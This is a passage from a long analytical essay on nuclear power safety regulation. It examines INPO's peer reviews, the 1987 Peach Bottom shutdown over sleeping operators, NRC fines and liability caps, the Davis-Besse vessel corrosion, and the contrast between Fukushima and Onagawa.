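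A commission set up by President Carter urged the industry to raise its standards, train its operators better and share what it learned. The utilities founded INPO that December. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and partly to an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory. Utilities evidently felt they had to join, although no law required it.

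Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of what followed. Its title comes from Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told the heads of other utilities that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, 2012). Rees argues that this common danger produced an "industrial morality", a shared understanding of how a responsible operator behaves. INPO put "communal pressure" on utilities that fell short of it, and over time responsibility became part of how the companies worked.

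That danger alone would not remove each utility's temptation to free ride on the others. If Rees is right, utilities should respond to criticism from their peers even when ignoring it would be cheaper.

### From the visit to the insurance premium

A review begins with a visit by INPO staff and "peer evaluators", experienced people from other plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with objectives that the industry helped to write. Ellis likens this to an "open book quiz". At the end of the review, the team presents its conclusions to the utility's chief executive. Some of INPO's field notes from a 1985 visit to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, survive among papers that John Austin (1988), the president of the company that ran it, later sent to the NRC. Each sheet states an objective, for example that supervisors should monitor and improve daily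 work, followed by the evaluators' findings and a recommendation. By August 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, or roughly one every two years at each plant.

INPO also gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At first it circulated its reports throughout the industry, hoping to shame the weaker plants. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them strangely tactful. The evaluators were "pulling their punches" because the chief executives who controlled INPO were worried that the reports could hurt them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis has said that discussions became more candid.

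The grades remained known within the industry. Chief executives must attend meetings to discuss them, according to Claims Journal. One executive, who called the practice "management by embarrassment", told Rees that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, would put the latest grades on a screen with each utility's name. Those with a 1 got praise and a plaque, and those with a 4 or a 5 sat through a frank discussion of their problems.

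A bad grade can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. By 1984 it had made access to INPO's reports a condition of cover for Peach Bottom's owner, Philadelphia Electric. A utility with a poor grade would struggle to find another insurer, because NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage" in the country, according to the rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold utilities to account but gives no figures, so it is hard to say whether utilities respond more to premiums or to embarrassment. NEIL's cover is for the utilities' own property, and accident liability law deals separately with harm to neighbours.

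Taylor and Wolak report that INPO has several times pressed an owner to shut down a reactor, delay a restart or replace its managers. If the owner refuses, INPO can complain to the board, the insurer and the NRC, but only the NRC can force the plant to close.

INPO no longer relies on visits alone. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that since about 2023 every station has reported the same data, which INPO uses to sort stations into four levels of monitoring. Just under 70 per cent are at the lightest level, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. Concentrating on the weakest plants makes sense, as it did for the pollution inspectors in Gujarat, provided that INPO can identify those plants from the data.

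### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is the best-documented case of a utility that resisted INPO. A long confidential letter from Pate, which is among the papers Austin forwarded, sets out INPO's dealings with the company. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives the regulator's side. Both bodies had warned the company repeatedly before the NRC closed the plant:

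| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the top executives | |
| June 1985 | | Inspector sees an operator who appears to be asleep |
| December 1985 to May 1986 | Gives its lowest grade, a 5, and follows up with letters, a meeting and another visit | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management and proposes a fine |
| October to November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
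| March 1987 | | Receives a tip about sleeping operators and orders a shutdown |

INPO identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, when it told Philadelphia Electric of a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. The company's executives were defensive, and Pate wrote to the chief executive about that as well. The NRC had no more success with penalties. Its $200,000 fine in June 1986 followed three earlier fines for errors by the plant's staff.

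Neither body's reviewers uncovered how bad things were. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told management what they saw in the control room, without result, and then told the NRC, which received the tip on 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down one reactor within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling.

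In April the chief executive asked INPO to form a panel of five people from the industry to help the plant recover. In August, without properly consulting the panel, the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that put most of the blame on the plant. Pate told a committee of the company's directors that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that improvements would not last unless headquarters changed too.

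The NRC was not satisfied, and in September its chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). One executive told a panel member afterwards that the meeting had gone about as expected and was just one of the necessary hurdles. INPO visited again that month and lowered the grade back to 5. In October the NRC put off further review of the plan until the company revised it.

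INPO was still struggling to learn what had happened. Philadelphia Electric had interviewed its staff about the sleeping and had given the results to the NRC in August. When INPO asked to see them in December, the company at first refused. After Pate insisted, an INPO manager was able to read the results, a seven-inch stack of paper, at the company's headquarters. Witnesses described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

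Pate's letter went to the directors' committee on 11 January 1988. In it, he called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and traced its cause to headquarters. He wrote that supervisors and operators had lost their jobs, but nobody in the corporate organisation seemed to have been held accountable. He also thought that the company was adding too many outside checkers and committees to please the NRC, and that this would weaken its managers' sense of responsibility. INPO asked the company to send copies to the NRC, to NEIL and to the plant's co-owners.

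According to the campaign group TMIA (2019), Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned as president on 3 February, after the criticism had become public. But the NRC dates his retirement and the chief executive's to March. Their successors submitted a revised plan in April that adopted some of INPO's recommendations.

In August the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present and former operators $500 to $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC had never before fined individual operators. The company put the cost of the shutdown at $58 million for 1987 alone, far more than its fine. The NRC accepted the revised plan in October 1988. In April 1989 it voted to allow a restart, after its staff concluded that the company had dealt with the "root causes", according to the Los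 Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, present the case as an example of INPO's power to make a utility comply. They write that criticism from the industry panel led the board to remove the top managers. They don't mention the NRC's shutdown order, although the company asked for the panel only after that order. For more than two years, INPO's warnings and the NRC's meetings and fines had failed to change the company. It changed its leadership only after both reactors had stopped earning money.

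INPO still seems to have affected the outcome. The NRC also blamed management, but Pate took the complaint to the directors, who could replace the executives, and said plainly that the people at the top should answer for what had happened. Nobody can tell whether the directors would have acted without the letter, but the letter alone would probably not have been enough, because INPO had been telling the company much the same thing since 1984.

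The NRC was more lenient two decades later, when security guards at Peach Bottom napped on duty. It neither closed the plant nor fined anybody. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the NRC's formal finding to a bad school report. The piece acknowledges that the 1980s case was different because managers had known about the sleeping and tolerated it.

### Better plants, for several possible reasons

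American reactors have performed much better since INPO began. They ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010 their capacity factor, which is the electricity they produce as a share of what they could produce at full power all year, was about 91 per cent. A 1996 study by Paul David and colleagues, which Taylor and Wolak summarise, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell significantly after the accident and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. An INPO index that combines output with safety measures, such as the number of automatic shutdowns, nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

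For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the best of its five performance categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence.

Higher output doesn't necessarily mean that a reactor is safer. A well-maintained reactor produces more because it breaks down less often, but a reactor can also produce more for a while if its owner postpones a necessary shutdown. The decline in unplanned outages is more reassuring because each outage suggests that something went wrong, though outages are still only a rough guide to the risk of a meltdown.

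It is much harder to show how much of the improvement is due to INPO, since there are no unreviewed American plants for comparison. Comparing the years before and after 1979 doesn't help much either, because the NRC also changed its oversight in response to Three Mile Island. David and colleagues showed that outages fell after the accident, but that result doesn't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

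Humera Khan's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), has been cited in this debate as evidence for INPO. Khan built a computer model of how information moves through the nuclear industry and linked it to an existing model of a utility. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the simulations. The model helps explain how INPO could improve a plant by spreading lessons that each utility would otherwise have to learn for itself. But the results depend on the model's assumptions, and measuring INPO's actual effect would require evidence of how the same plants would have performed without it.

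One of several rival explanations is that owners retired weak plants, which raises the average even if the surviving plants get no better. If ninety reactors run at 70 per cent of capacity and ten at 40 per cent, the average is 67 per cent, and closing the ten raises it to 70. Retirements may account for some of the improvement in earlier years, but owners retired no plants between 1998 and the start of 2012, and output kept rising.

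Another possible explanation is that operators learned from experience. Taylor and Wolak cite several studies that found such learning. One compared the United States with France, where plants had standard designs and each operator ran several of them, and found that the French reached high efficiency much sooner. American ownership later became more concentrated too, and the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Learning is only partly a separate explanation from INPO's work, though, because a large part of INPO's job is to spread lessons between plants.

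Financial incentives may also have mattered. In 1988 California fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so the owner earned more when the reactors ran more. Other states adopted similar schemes. Later many plants began selling into competitive wholesale markets, and researchers found that their output rose more than that of plants under traditional price regulation. This evidence has an advantage over any available for INPO, because researchers could compare plants inside and outside the new markets. It explains why reactors ran more, but it doesn't show that the same incentives made them safer. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might keep an ageing reactor running through a safety problem when prices are very high.

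INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit. Its reviewers found specific faults and came back to check whether the owner had fixed them, which very likely had some effect. But nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how large that effect was.

### Morality under a watchful regulator

The way chief executives talk about INPO is some good evidence for Rees's thesis. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors but was less clear about some of its coal plants. A call from INPO's head was one to return immediately, though there was no fine for ignoring it. Insurance premiums also seem unlikely to explain why executives squirmed when their grades appeared on a screen.

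It is less clear that this was morality. The executive who described the screen to Rees attributed its effect to "pride or ego", and pride requires an audience. A shared principle, unlike a fear of looking bad, should also work at night when nobody is watching. It did not at Peach Bottom, although the company had belonged to INPO for years and its executives had presumably heard the speeches about hostages.

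The utilities also had unusually little to gain by being careless. In the 1980s state regulators let them charge customers enough to recover reasonable costs, including the cost of safety. Ellis adds that the utilities served separate regions with little competition, used nearly identical technology and kept few secrets from one another. In Ostrom's experiments, people kept their promises less reliably as the temptation to break them grew. The utilities faced little temptation, so INPO's success is weak evidence that an industrial morality would hold up in a more competitive business.

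Jack Devanney, a critic of INPO, thinks its purpose is to protect the industry from an enormous claim for damages. In his view, INPO promotes safety culture out of financial prudence and pursues safety with too little regard for cost. He points out that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. But avoiding such a claim is an interest the whole industry shares, so individual utilities still need pressure from the grades, the meetings and the insurer to comply.

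Those pressures may be enough to move a cooperative utility, but the evidence from Peach Bottom suggests that INPO needs a regulator willing to close the plant when a utility is stubborn. Ellis lists among the lessons of INPO's history that self-regulation is "not sufficient". Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, considered recommending a similar body for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. The most defensible version of Rees's thesis is therefore that utilities developed real professional norms, which may have guided much of their daily work, but always while facing a common financial threat and a regulator with the power to shut down their plants.

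INPO's secrecy makes any stronger conclusion difficult. People who live near a plant cannot see its grade, and outside researchers cannot check whether good grades go to safe plants. INPO's founders wanted directors from outside the industry but gave up the idea because utilities might not have accepted such a board. Utility chief executives therefore oversee the body that grades their plants. Some commentators think the NRC leaves too much to INPO and too readily adopts its standards.

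Confidentiality has a benefit, since INPO's reports were bland when other utilities could read them. However, Philadelphia Electric's executives withstood three years of candid private criticism, and the president left within days of that criticism reaching the regulator and the public. The shutdown had already weakened the president's position, so publicity was not the only reason for the departure. It may still be best to keep a report private at first and release it to the regulator if the owner does nothing.

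INPO's grades are fallible. It raised Peach Bottom's grade five months before the shutdown, when operators may already have been sleeping in the control room. Its evaluators had noticed real improvements in some areas, and the new grade, a 4, was still poor. But scheduled visits can easily miss this kind of misconduct, because operators know when to stay awake. Years later, the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse corroded badly while that plant was also under INPO's review.

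### The start-ups of 2026

Dozens of new companies now want to build reactors in the United States, and some are reluctant to join the system. The Department of Energy runs a pilot programme for advanced reactors, for which President Trump set a goal of sustaining nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. Camacho found in April that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

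Some newer companies, including TerraPower and X-energy, are among the eleven reactor vendors in INPO's supplier programme, and seven more vendors have signed non-disclosure agreements. Many of the start-ups have only designs on paper, and INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, so a company that is years from running a small reactor could reasonably wait to see what membership would involve.

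Even so, the conditions that Ellis thought had made INPO work are mostly missing. The start-ups compete for the same investors and customers, their designs differ, and they want to protect their intellectual property. None of them was operating reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to question anything that does not contribute directly to profits. They could also free ride on a reputation that others spent decades building.

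INPO's role in the pilot is also unsettled. Reactors in the pilot can operate under the authority of the Department of Energy, and Place told Gallier that INPO has historically had little to do with reactors at the department's sites. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion in March, its chairman, Ho Nieh, described the department as "the promoter" of nuclear power and the NRC as the independent regulator. Until these reactors go commercial, the department will oversee the safety of some of them while also promoting nuclear power, and INPO will peer-review them only if their owners ask.

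Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less. It reviewed its whole programme of routine reactor inspections in 2025, and a senior official at the March discussion said the proposed changes largely reflect the industry's long record of improvement. Nieh, who has worked at the NRC, at a utility and with INPO, cited that experience as a reason for confidence in the changes. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

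That may be true, and an agency with limited staff has good reason not to repeat what INPO already does well. But the industry achieved its record while the NRC was inspecting at the old rate, so the record isn't evidence that fewer inspections would be enough. At Peach Bottom, INPO was the more intrusive reviewer and understood the management better, but the NRC received the tip and its inspector saw the sleeping operator. Under the new plan, the NRC could still close plants but would have fewer chances to find out when it should.

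An adviser to Aalo, a reactor start-up, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Light oversight would give start-ups less reason to join INPO, just when the NRC is relying on INPO to justify inspecting less. Some pressure to cooperate will remain. Companies that seek a licence under either of the NRC's two traditional sets of rules must meet its training requirements, and INPO is already working with newcomers on accreditation. Insurers also use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, so a start-up that stays out may have to justify that decision to them.

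## State regulation, liability and profit in nuclear safety

The NRC could close Peach Bottom because Congress has given it powers that INPO and the insurers lack. It seldom goes that far, and most of its actions at a plant are much milder. Its instruments form roughly the kind of pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

### From the inspector's rounds to prosecution

Resident inspectors form the base of the NRC's oversight. The NRC has stationed them at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and each plant has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and check whether the plant meets federal safety requirements. They live nearby, but according to an NRC booklet, strict rules forbid them even to socialise with plant employees. The rules guard against regulatory capture, because an inspector who works among a plant's staff every day may start to see its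 problems as they do.

When inspectors find a fault at an operating reactor, the NRC usually grades it by colour. Its August 2025 enforcement policy defined green as very low safety significance, white as low to moderate, yellow as substantial and red as high (NRC, 2025). The NRC (2026) has since removed those descriptions from the policy but still uses the colours. A green finding normally brings no formal notice if the plant has a sound programme for correcting its own faults. More serious findings bring a notice of violation, and the owner usually has to explain in writing what went wrong and how it will fix it. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that much of this grading depends on the professional judgement of NRC staff, and that the system gives managers incentives to report problems themselves.

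The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. But a colour-graded finding normally carries no fine unless the violation had actual consequences. An owner whose faulty pump might have contributed to a meltdown, but didn't, will usually get a bad grade and more oversight but no fine. The NRC handles deliberate violations and false reports separately, and is more willing to fine for them. In those cases, the owner may pay nothing, a standard amount or double that amount, depending mainly on its recent record, whether it found the problem itself and how promptly it fixed it.

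The NRC's fines are small. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts 71 serious enforcement actions in 2025, 23 of them involving operating reactors. Only 12 of the 71 came with fines, totaling $203,400, and none fell on a reactor licensee. The NRC considers the large share without fines a good sign because it suggests that most licensees find and correct violations themselves. That may be right, but fines of this size could hardly deter a reactor owner anyway. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, so one day of closure costs its owner nearly five times the total fines the NRC proposed that year.

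The policy reflects this limit on fines. It says they should not put a licensee out of business or make it less able to operate safely, and that the NRC uses orders when it wants to stop an activity. An order can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It can take effect immediately, without a prior hearing, if public safety requires it or the violation was wilful. The NRC can also bar individuals from the industry. Many orders simply make a negotiated settlement binding. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024* lists three of these "confirmatory orders" alongside 14 proposed fines.

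The NRC refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. Its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records 62 completed investigations and highlights one prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act. The office opened 23 investigations into discrimination, which includes retaliation against whistleblowers, up from 19 the year before. These investigations are important despite their small number, because a tip led to the shutdown of Peach Bottom.

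### What every operator pays for one operator's accident

Fines and orders punish an owner for breaking the rules, while liability is supposed to make the owner pay for the harm. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover a catastrophic reactor accident and companies were unwilling to build reactors without that cover. Congress has since extended the act several times, most recently to the end of 2065.

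The Price-Anderson Act provides money for victims in two layers. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site. If claims exceed that, every owner of a large reactor in the United States pays a retrospective premium, which falls due only after an accident. The premium is limited to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if necessary, with a yearly limit of about $25 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15.8 billion including the surcharge, and the two together to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not said who would pay for it.

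Under the retrospective premium, an accident in Ohio could cost a utility in Arizona hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes Walter McCarthy's remark about hostages literally true. The premium gives owners a good reason to support INPO but much less reason to be careful at their own plants, because an owner with one reactor pays about $166 million into the second layer whether the reactor that melts down is its own or somebody else's. Its contribution is about 1 per cent of the total, and insurers and other owners pay nearly all the rest. The cover also extends to suppliers, so a company that designed a faulty valve would normally pay the victims nothing itself.

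In a serious accident, the owner mainly stands to lose the plant. Suppose such an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders and would destroy a plant worth $5 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $5.25 million a year to society. It is worth only about $258,000 a year to the owner, who would lose the plant and the $166 million premium. An owner who considers only money would therefore reject the precaution if it cost $1 million a year, even though it is worth more than five times that to society.

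The cap causes part of this gap, but not most of it. If Congress abolished the cap and the company had $20 billion in total assets, an accident would cost the company everything, and the precaution would be worth $1 million a year to it. That is about four times as much as before but still less than a fifth of the precaution's value to society, because the company could not pay for all the harm, a problem Shavell describes. A larger pool would help victims, but it would do little to encourage precautions unless the owner at fault had to contribute more than the others.

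These figures are only illustrative, and economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to owners. In *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), Dubin and Rothwell examined the act's safety incentives when total cover was only about $660 million. They later valued the cap at about $22 million per reactor a year, but Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. These estimates depend heavily on the probability of accidents, which are too rare for anyone to have measured it.

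Devanney would repeal the act, have inspectors report directly to the insurers and let plants shop around for inspection services that the insurers accept. The insurers' approval is essential. In Gujarat, where no insurer stood to lose money from a false report, plants chose their own auditors and the auditors lied for them. The proposal's weakness is that an insurer would care about losses only up to the amount it had agreed to pay.

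### Inspectors and violations

Nuclear inspections are hard to evaluate because inspection reports list only the violations that inspectors noticed. If one plant has ten violations and its inspector notices 30 per cent of them, while another has four and its inspector notices 75 per cent, both reports will list three. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used more than a thousand NRC inspections to estimate separately how often plants broke the rules and how good inspectors were at noticing violations. The models allowed for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein used them to rank plants by their tendency to break rules and to study whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences.

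Feinstein's method improved on counting citations, but it depends on assumptions about things nobody observed. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, call these assumptions "rather arbitrary" because no economic theory guided them. They still regard Feinstein's findings as consistent with their own finding that monitoring improves plants' compliance.

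Bizet and colleagues' evidence comes from France, where one company, EDF, runs all the reactors. A 2006 law requires every département with a nuclear station to have a local commission of elected officials, environmentalists, trade unionists and experts. Plant managers report to each commission at two or three meetings a year, and most commissions invite the press. The commissions can't punish anyone, though some hire their own experts. Their budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. Commissions near more worrying plants might get more money, so Bizet and colleagues used changes in funding caused by errors in the départements' revenue forecasts, which should have nothing to do with reactor safety.

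Giving a commission an extra €2,000 a year improved managers' compliance with incident-reporting rules by about 1 per cent. It had no significant effect on safety, which the researchers judged partly by automatic reactor shutdowns because managers cannot hide them. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean that publicity has made managers more honest, not that plants have become less safe. A regulator that punishes plants for high counts could end up with less information.

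Inspectors' experience may also matter. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) find in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in staff emergency training scores. They value this at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry, a large estimate to base on such a small change in scores. The uneven allocation is still relevant while experienced staff are leaving the agency.

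### Plants that passed to profit-seeking owners

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Unlike the utilities, which could pass reasonable costs on to customers, the new owners kept whatever they saved, and critics feared they would cut spending on safety.

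Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the transferred reactors with changes at those that stayed with utilities, which removes the effect of industry-wide changes such as a new NRC rule. The measures were fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. On all of them, the transferred plants did at least as well as the others and probably better, even though their output rose by about 10 percentage points. The estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon.

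Hausman attributes the result to the cost of shutdowns. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money each day it is idle, and a safety incident can shut it for months. But if a fault harms nobody, the plant may stay shut that long only because a regulator insists on it. In this account, the profit motive encourages safety through the NRC's power to close plants, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation.

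The improvement is doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. Hausman's original study is still decent evidence against the fear that profit-seeking owners would let their plants decay, but it is weak evidence that these owners made the plants safer.

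None of these measures captures the risk of a catastrophe. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) examined losses from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. It found that incidents became rarer after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but that the distribution of the largest losses did not clearly change. If that is right, the industry became better at preventing incidents but not noticeably better at stopping them from growing. Fewer incidents would still mean fewer disasters. The comparison rests on groups of only 25 events each.

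Hausman adds that the incentive may fail at a plant about to close, because an owner who expects no future profits has little reason to pay for repairs.

### Davis-Besse and the cost of waiting

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid from leaking cooling water had corroded a football-sized hole through the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure of the reactor. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel, and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

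The corrosion had been growing for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant and INPO's teams visited it. One sign was that rust particles were clogging the containment building's air filters, which staff had to change every few days. The company, FirstEnergy, had also left boric acid deposits on the vessel head that hid the metal beneath them.

The NRC nearly intervened in time. After inspectors found cracks at a similar plant, it asked owners of vulnerable reactors to examine their vessel heads by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling in the spring, and assured the NRC that the reactor was safe. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, but their managers accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company expense.

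The inspector general's finding supports a charge of regulatory capture, but the NRC's managers also believed, partly because of what FirstEnergy told them, that the risk of waiting six weeks was small. Coercion worked to some extent at Davis-Besse, since the threat of an order got the reactor shut earlier than its owner wanted. It would probably have worked better if the regulator had known what the company's own engineers had reason to suspect.

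The NRC later fined FirstEnergy about $5.5 million for violations that included its poor inspections in 2000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. Juries acquitted a contractor but convicted two former employees of making false statements, and both received probation. The two-year shutdown cost the company far more than these penalties, about $600 million in repairs and replacement power.

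Those figures fit the pattern at Peach Bottom, where the lost output also cost far more than the fine. Another plant's owner who had read about Davis-Besse would have had a strong financial reason to inspect their own vessel head. FirstEnergy had the same reason beforehand but did not act on it. Its managers may have judged that corrosion was unlikely, or that someone else would be in charge when it appeared. Either way, they did not expect the loss, so its size did not prompt them to act.

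Complaints that the NRC was too close to the industry were already old by then. The campaign group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. It also cited a 1993 inspector general's report in which inspectors said they had been under pressure not to find violations. In the same period, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader compared the NRC's public reports with what it said were leaked INPO reviews. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported the group's finding that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had identified. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's inspections go beyond the agency's. This is a fair answer, since the lapses from best practice that the NRC left out were not necessarily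 violations.

### Fukushima and Onagawa

Japan had a worse case of regulatory capture. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the north-east coast sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi power station, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the utilities for much of its expertise. In the early 1990s, a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It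 asked the utilities to draft reasons why this was unnecessary. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. The company commissioned further study instead of building defences, and gave the regulator the figure four days before the tsunami struck.

Fukushima shows that a government can have all the necessary laws and still exert very little coercion. The regulator had the legal power to demand more, so the accident is not evidence that coercive regulation fails when a regulator tries to use it. Japanese law even made the operator, TEPCO, responsible for informing nearby municipalities, according to *Krisenmanagement in Kerntechnischen Notfällen* (2025), which puts the share reached on the first day at 10 per cent.

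Liability did not make TEPCO careful either, although Japanese law sets no cap on what an operator owes. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the accident, including dismantling the plant, at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion. TEPCO could not pay that, and the state took control of the company to keep it in business. As with Price-Anderson, bankruptcy limits what an operator can pay even without a legal cap. The courts did not hold TEPCO's former managers liable either. They acquitted three of criminal negligence, and in 2025 an appeal court overturned an order that four former managers pay the company 13.3 trillion yen.

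The reactors at the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the coast and nearer to the earthquake's epicentre, shut down safely. The plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, had the same regulator, the same liability law and much the same technology as TEPCO. Tohoku Electric had built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level, and the tsunami reached about 13 metres. Although the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, the main buildings stayed above the water. Several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter in the plant's gymnasium.

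In 2014, Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati of the University of Southern California attributed the difference to safety culture. When Tohoku Electric was planning the plant in the late 1960s, estimates put the largest likely tsunami at about 3 metres, and some experts thought a site at 12 metres would be ample. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, insisted on nearly 15. The company kept studying past tsunamis, including one in 869, and strengthened the bank below the plant when its estimates rose. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in heavy equipment and pump seawater.

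This is probably the best evidence from the nuclear industry that principles can matter without outside pressure. No rule required the extra height, and no insurer or inspector asked for it. Both companies faced the same law, so the law cannot explain why one built higher.

Local memory may explain the difference between Onagawa and Fukushima as much as corporate values do. Tohoku Electric's engineers and customers lived on a coast that tsunamis had devastated in 1896 and 1933, while TEPCO served Tokyo and had built its plant outside its own service area. Onagawa also stood less than a metre above the tsunami after the ground sank, and only one of its five external power lines still worked. A country with 54 reactors cannot count on having someone like Hirai on every planning committee, and TEPCO's managers professed much the same commitment to safety as Tohoku Electric's. If a regulator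 had required at Fukushima what Tohoku Electric chose to do at Onagawa, the character of TEPCO's managers would have mattered much less.

A third plant, Tokai, south of Fukushima, suggests that a credible estimate from a local government can prompt safety work that the national regulator has not secured. In 2007 the prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate, and the plant's owner raised a protective wall around its seawater pumps. The work was not quite complete when the tsunami came, but most of the pumps survived and kept the reactor cool.

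### Has nuclear regulation become too strict?

Many people in the industry think regulators have instead been too strict. They argue that rules which add great cost and little safety keep countries from building reactors, and that the coal and gas plants used in their place pollute the air and warm the climate. Devanney complains that INPO's chief executive, testifying to Congress in 2019, never mentioned the harm done by other sources of electricity.

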